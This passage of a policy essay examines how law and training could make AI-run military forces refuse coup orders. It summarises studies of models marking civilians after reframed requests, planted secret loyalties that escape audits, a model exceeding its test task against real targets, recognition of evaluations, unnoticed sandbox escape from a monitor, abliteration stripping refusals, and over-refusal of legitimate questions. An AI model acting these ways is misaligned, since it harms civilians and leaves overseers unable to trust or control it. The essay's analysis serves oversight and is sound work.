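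The government could publish a specification stating which orders the models it uses should refuse and who may change that list. Outsiders currently struggle to see even the contracts. The Intercept had to sue to get the records of Pentagon deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

An enemy who knew the battlefield rules could stage situations that make a model refuse, which is a good reason to keep those rules secret. That risk hardly applies to a rule against shutting down a legislature. The domestic rules could be public and the rest classified, with cleared legislators able to read them all. An executive that wanted to drop a domestic refusal would then have to either announce the change or depart from its own published rules. Publication would not prove that a model follows its specification,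 though.

Requiring a second approval for each new model would make this stronger. The executive could propose the model, and a technical office answerable to the legislature could check it against the specification before the force installed it. The office would need to work quickly, or commanders would complain, with some justification, that it was leaving them with outdated software during a war.

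**Statutory rules.** In the United States, Congress would usually set these rules through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so a provision in it has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the fiscal 2027 bill for this purpose.

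The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on AI and autonomous weapons into its version of the defense bill. One provision came from Senator Kelly, whose rank the Pentagon had tried to reduce. It is meant to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

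By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had not moved past committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The committee's AI rules were not yet binding, because the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Negotiators often drop provisions that appear in only one version.

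Even if it becomes law, a requirement of human authority over force would do little to stop a coup led by a president, because a president who orders drones to surround the legislature is a human exercising that authority. A statute against such a coup would have to name the acts that no automated force may carry out, whoever orders them, and forbid anyone to install a model that would not refuse them. It should not need yearly renewal, because a president could then veto the next renewal and wait for the statute to lapse.

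**Logs open to legislators.** A system could automatically send a record of each refusal to a small group of legislators from both parties. The volume would be manageable even under the broad rule, since the force in the earlier example, with 10,000 orders a year, would send about 109 reports a year, or roughly two a week. The legislators would also need to hear about changes to the model and about overrides, since a plotter would try to avoid causing a refusal.

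US law already provides a model for this kind of secrecy by letting the president limit notice of especially sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. But the president controls what those leaders learn, which would be a serious flaw here, so the system should send its reports to them directly. A plotter could still cut the connection, but if the system also had to send a daily signal, the legislators would at least know from a missing one that something was wrong.

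**Fast judicial review.** Anthropic's case shows how slowly courts can move even when they try to hurry. The company filed its petition in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and an emergency motion two days later. The judges took four weeks to deny the motion and put the case on an expedited schedule, and they ruled 200 days after the petition. The California court was quicker and temporarily blocked the other designation in late March. Either pace would be far too slow to stop a force at the doors of parliament. In Seoul, that had to be done within three hours.

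A standing duty judge could be a better choice, since judges already rule on urgent warrants this way. If several judges were on call and the system chose one at random, plotters could not be sure whom to bribe or detain. The judge would also need a clear statute, or might defer to the military. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon during an active military conflict when it denied Anthropic's emergency motion, and a president planning a coup would probably claim that such a conflict was under way.

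The force's default action while it waits for a judge matters as much as the judge's speed. American surveillance law lets the attorney general start an emergency wiretap and then apply to a special court within seven days. An order to shut out a legislature should need approval first, so members could keep entering until a judge approved the closure. The short list of exceptions would still let a commander clear the chamber for a fire or a bomb. If the doors stayed open by default, the court could take until morning to decide, and a plotter would gain nothing by cutting the court's telephone lines.

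## Whether refusal can be trained, tested and preserved

A law that forbids automated forces to close parliament protects no one unless the machines follow it, even if a judge is on call to apply it. Engineers have to train a neural network until it behaves as the law requires, because they cannot write the rule into it as a line of code. They then use tests to estimate how the network will behave in situations they did not anticipate.

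### How developers train a refusal

The process starts with a model specification. Suppose it contains one rule from the short list discussed earlier, that the AI must never use force to keep legislators out of their chamber, except to clear it for a fire or a bomb.

The developer then turns the rule into examples. Writers, often with help from another AI model, compose thousands of orders and a good response to each. Some orders break the rule openly, and others describe the violation in euphemisms like "protect the members". In both cases, the good response is to decline, give the reason and still accept recall. In a stage called supervised fine-tuning, engineers use these examples to adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such responses more likely.

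In the next stage, the system responds several times to each new order, a person or another model scores the responses against the specification, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the system acts in the world, graders should also score its actions in simulated missions, because a unit could announce a refusal and still park its trucks across the entrance. Testers then try orders that were not in the training data, and the developer writes new examples wherever the system fails.

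The training data also needs lawful orders that look suspicious. Lamerton and Roger (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, where they deliberately trained models to misbehave in one narrow kind of situation. A model whose training included conversations that only resembled that situation behaved normally in 98.5% of such conversations, compared with 78% for a model trained without them. A system trained only on coup orders would probably overreact in the same way, and might refuse any order to guard a parliament.

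Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because systems can behave well for different reasons. One system might refuse to keep legislators out of parliament because it recognises that parliament could not meet. Another might refuse any order containing the word "parliament", and a third might refuse any order that resembles a test. All three could get the same score, but the second would obey if the commander gave map coordinates instead of naming the building, and the third could obey in a real coup.

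Even a perfect score on 3,000 independent tests cannot confidently rule out an error rate of one in 1,000, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The result also applies only to orders like those in the tests, and a plotter would look for different ones.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests reveal little about how models behave under the time pressure and hierarchy of military operations. A model that refuses an isolated typed request might respond differently after two days of lawful orders from the same commander.

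### Tests of current models

Most of the public evidence comes from general-purpose models that answer questions or label images, and few of the tests resemble a coup. The closest to an automated force is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study that the testing company published on 17 November. It covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), and had three exercises:

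- Models marked targets in drone images, most of them from a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine that the researchers had built in software and filled with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances.
- Models reported whether a drone's camera showed any people. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw the result.
- Models marked targets in real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian town where the school strike described earlier took place.

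Models seldom refused. About half identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026). *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 selected at least one target in 71% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36% and GPT-6 Astra in 6%. The remaining trials were not necessarily all refusals, since a model can also accept the task and mark nothing.

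In the satellite exercise, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never did. But refusals mostly disappeared when the researchers reframed the task as harmless. Astra then selected targets in the great majority of trials, and all three OpenAI models sometimes marked the school. Most models also continued after being shown casualties. In one run of the second exercise, Astra continued through all 30 locations, even though an image of a strike's aftermath followed 20 of its reports.

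The study did not measure refusal of unlawful orders. Marking an enemy tank is normally lawful in war, and a law-following military system should do it. Models also often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, which is more worrying. Vals AI did not assess how accurate the models would be in a real weapon or whether their choices complied with the law of war. It also did not ask them to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. That refusal protects people less than it seems, because another program could take the coordinates and order the strike.

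No separate screening program, or classifier, blocked any of the researchers' requests, so the models' own training was the only protection. Anthropic said the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on how its models handle drones.

An earlier study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as decision-makers in 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Those models are now old, but the Vals AI results suggest that newer ones still have the problem.

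Models also refuse many legitimate military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that a soldier might ask, written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates ran from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%. The rates for ordinary orders would be much lower, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable.

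The two studies used different models, so their results can only be compared roughly. Still, refusals often seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on whether the act is lawful. A soldier's honest question about terrorist tactics can sound worse than a request to mark objects in a photograph. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is closer to what a military would need, because its 519 prompts come from military doctrine and it measures accuracy as well as refusal. It found critical gaps in the 21 commercial models it covered.

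*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models respond to requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. When the user would gain power by taking it from another party, the models refused 23.6% of the time. The rate was 13.8% when the other party was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Every model refused these requests more often than requests to gain power without taking it from anyone.

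Models therefore seem to have a weak general reluctance to help people take power from others. The 59% figure is not an estimate of how often they would help with coups, because the requests did not specify any means, so many of the goals could have been pursued lawfully, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning. Models refused more often when the requester claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter in a force where orders pass through other AI systems.

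In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Andy Hall asked models more directly for help with authoritarian projects. Some refused the plain requests, but all complied when he disguised the requests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, finding that the strictest of the ten models they studied were not the hardest to get around.

Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese-developed models refused political requests about China more often than the same requests about other countries. These models were reluctant to help people organise even in support of the government. The experiments could not show which part of the models' development caused this. But if refusals can depend this closely on politics, a government could also end up with a force that refuses to help anyone who resists it.

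### How many errors are acceptable

Suppose an automated force receives 1,000,000 orders over several years, and 100 of them are unlawful. The system refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Refused | Carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Lawful orders | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one in 102 refusals is correct. For half of them to be correct, the rate at which the system wrongly refuses lawful orders would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

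Whether so many false refusals are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. By the rule derived earlier, refusing is better when *p*, the probability that an order is unlawful, is greater than *R*/(*R* + *C*), where *R* is the harm from refusing a lawful order and *C* is the harm from obeying an unlawful one. If *C* is 99 times *R*, refusing is better when *p* is above 1%.

At that ratio, the system in the example does slightly more harm than good. Its false refusals cause 9,999*R* of harm, while its correct refusals prevent 99 × 99*R*, or 9,801*R*. On average, an order it refuses has a 0.98% chance of being unlawful, just under the threshold. If obeying an unlawful order were 1,000 times as bad as refusing a lawful one, as it might be for an order that ended an elected government, the refusals would prevent about ten times as much harm as they caused.

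Pausing to ask lowers *R*, because it only delays a lawful order. Suppose that refusing a lawful order does 100 units of harm, a five-minute pause does 1 unit and obeying an unlawful order does 9,900. The threshold for refusing outright is then a 1% chance that the order is unlawful. If a pause always led to the right decision, the threshold for pausing would be 1/9,901, or about 0.01%, so asking would be justified at much lower probabilities than refusing. At five minutes each, 9,999 unnecessary questions would take about 833 hours of someone's time, which is manageable over several years.

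But a pause doesn't always lead to the right decision. If *q* is the probability that asking stops an unlawful order, the threshold for pausing becomes *R*/(*R* + *qC*), where *R* is now the harm caused by the pause. If an independent judge would stop nine unlawful orders in ten, the threshold is barely higher than if the judge stopped them all. Asking the president who gave the order achieves almost nothing, because *q* is close to zero.

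The rule also fails if someone can manipulate the system's estimate of *p*. Suppose the system initially estimates a 60% chance that an order to close parliament is unlawful. The president then attaches a forged court ruling and invented reports of a bomb, and the estimate falls to 0.5%. The system correctly applies the rule and obeys, because the estimate is now below the 1% threshold.

This is another reason to use the short list and outside approval suggested earlier for the most dangerous acts, instead of an estimate of legality. The president's documents would then make no difference, although a plotter could still try to steal or forge the approval.

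### False information about the situation

A forged ruling misleads the system about the law, but a commander could also mislead it about whether anyone will get hurt. Models sometimes get this wrong even when nobody misleads them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

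In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Models from other companies made similar errors.

In a coup, a commander could encourage this belief by telling the force that the operation at parliament was an exercise and the members were actors. The reframed requests in the Vals AI study also worked by changing the apparent stakes. One precaution is to run exercises only on machines with no live weapons and to treat every order to an armed unit as real. Applying the short list during exercises would be simpler still, since few exercises require a machine to close a legislature.

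Accurate information would not solve the whole problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. A military system could likewise call an order unlawful when a tester asks, then carry it out during a mission. Testers therefore have to watch what it does as well as question it.

### Later retraining

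Changing a model can remove even reliable refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues showed how easily this can be done with EdgeRunner 20B, their company's military version of an open OpenAI model. It refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97% for the original, so training on military material had left the refusals in place. They then used abliteration, which finds a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. The share of questions the model answered rose from 3% to 69.5%, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%.

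FitzGerald and colleagues wanted to remove false refusals, and they recommend deeper training to reach zero refusals in military models. But the edit targets refusal in general. If a model's refusal to close parliament depends on the same internal pattern as its refusal to discuss explosives, a military that only wanted the model to discuss explosives could also remove its refusal to close parliament.

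Demand for such models already exists. A Pentagon document that The Intercept (2026) obtained describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work as having "minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing, so the description could fit either a model that answers every lawful question but refuses unlawful orders or a model that refuses nothing.

Who may order retraining is partly a legal question, but engineers can make unauthorised changes harder. If an outside office has to approve each new model, as suggested earlier, engineers could build units to run only versions with that office's digital signature. Liu and colleagues note that a restriction in a model's weights is copied along with the model, while one in the provider's surrounding software protects only that provider's service. A military that runs a model on its own computers may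 therefore be left with only the refusals in the weights, and anyone who can edit the weights can remove those too.

### Whether training for obedience spreads

Some researchers worry that training a model to obey every order could damage its behaviour far beyond the orders used in training. The main evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, while a model trained on secure code did not.

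They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. How the training generalized seems to have depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as its content.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so large modern systems may be more susceptible than the low count suggests. Models that initially behaved better also tended to deteriorate more.

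The damage usually came late in training, after a model had learned most of the task. Stopping early avoided it in five of the seven cases where it appeared, and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The damage was harder to separate from learning the task when the training material was closer in subject to the bad behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry could cause this kind of damage by training a model to refuse less, but they did not test military training. Unlike a model that betrays a user by secretly giving them unsafe code, a machine that carries out a lawful strike openly does what its commander asked. Given the result with the security class, training a model on lawful orders may not make it behave harmfully elsewhere.

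Training a model to obey unlawful orders is riskier. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explains emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. If that is right, a model trained to shoot prisoners on command could learn to obey any authority, to treat human life as unimportant, or both. The experiments with code cannot show which it would learn. FitzGerald and colleagues' work on abliteration does not answer this question either, because they mainly tested whether the edited model kept its skills, not whether it had become deceptive or hostile.

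These experiments give a military that wants strict obedience good reason to leave criminal orders out of the training data and to test the model's wider behaviour before and after training, though they do not show that strict obedience is impossible to train safely. But a model that has never practised obeying criminal orders may still refuse some of them, so the military would have to choose between full obedience and the safer training.

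### Hidden loyalties

A system could pass every refusal test and still secretly serve someone, a danger that Davidson and colleagues consider central to AI-enabled coups. Lamerton and Roger built small examples of such systems to see whether auditors could detect them, training three versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. When a user with extreme views seemed ready to act on them in ways that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

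The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what kind of situation triggered the behaviour. When they knew the name, they exposed the loyalty through direct questioning in up to five of 30 attempts.

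Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model could identify suspicious examples even when they were a small part of the data, though it made more mistakes as they became rarer. The loyalty persisted when only one training example in 32 was poisoned.

These were small models that gave harmful advice, and the auditors could only talk to them, not examine their internal workings. A loyalty in a weapon might be easier or harder to find. But few people are in a position to use an army for a coup, which would give military auditors an advantage. The auditors could repeat each test with orders that benefit the president, the defence secretary, the supplier's chief executive and a foreign government, and look for differences. They should also have the right to inspect the training data, because it is the most useful evidence.

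### Systems that recognise tests

All of this testing is less informative if the system can tell when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers therefore have very few examples of what the model does when it doesn't consider this. The figure does not show that the model behaved differently in those 96% of cases, or that it would misbehave outside a test.

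In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that an AI judge connected awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

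The same uncertainty applies to the Mythos 5 incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or awareness of the test.

An order to close parliament is unusual and dramatic, so a system may mistake a real one for a test. If the system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the mistake could help, because it would refuse the real order too. But if it reasons that nothing in a test is real, as Mythos 5 often did, it might obey. Developers therefore need to train a system to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. They can check this by giving it identical orders with and without signs of a test, or by altering its internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its choices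 change.

An unlawful plan can be carried out through routine orders that don't look like tests, such as a request to move a cordon 50 metres. A system that is careful only when it suspects a test would be least careful with these orders. Testers could hide such sequences among thousands of ordinary orders and use records of real missions to make them convincing.

### Whether law is easier to train than values

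*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts most of the legal proposal for law-following AI by O'Keefe and colleagues. It argues that giving legal duties to AI agents is feasible because Spanish law already imposes duties on some entities that are not legal persons, such as investment funds. It doubts the engineering, however, because an agent might learn "performative compliance", obeying the law when someone is checking and breaking it once oversight weakens.

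O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot reliably produce law-following AI. Hernandez Delgado objects that they give no technical reason to think law would be easier to train than human values. Choosing a better rule does not make a network more likely to learn it. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes. One that follows the spirit must judge what the law is for, which brings back the moral disagreements that law was supposed to avoid.

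This objection is strong against training a system to follow all law, but weaker against a short list of forbidden acts. Testers can often agree on whether a unit stopped legislators from entering, even if they disagree about constitutional theory. A clear rule makes failures easier to detect, but a system could still behave well only in tests.

Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark for legal compliance, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and monitoring after deployment. Monitoring has weaknesses too. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused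 to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

Some violations would be harder for a military unit to hide than for software. A camera that the force does not control can show a truck blocking the doors of parliament, whatever the system has written in its log. A camera is much less useful for detecting that a system has given opposition members longer security checks than everyone else, because someone would have to compare hundreds of stops before the vote.
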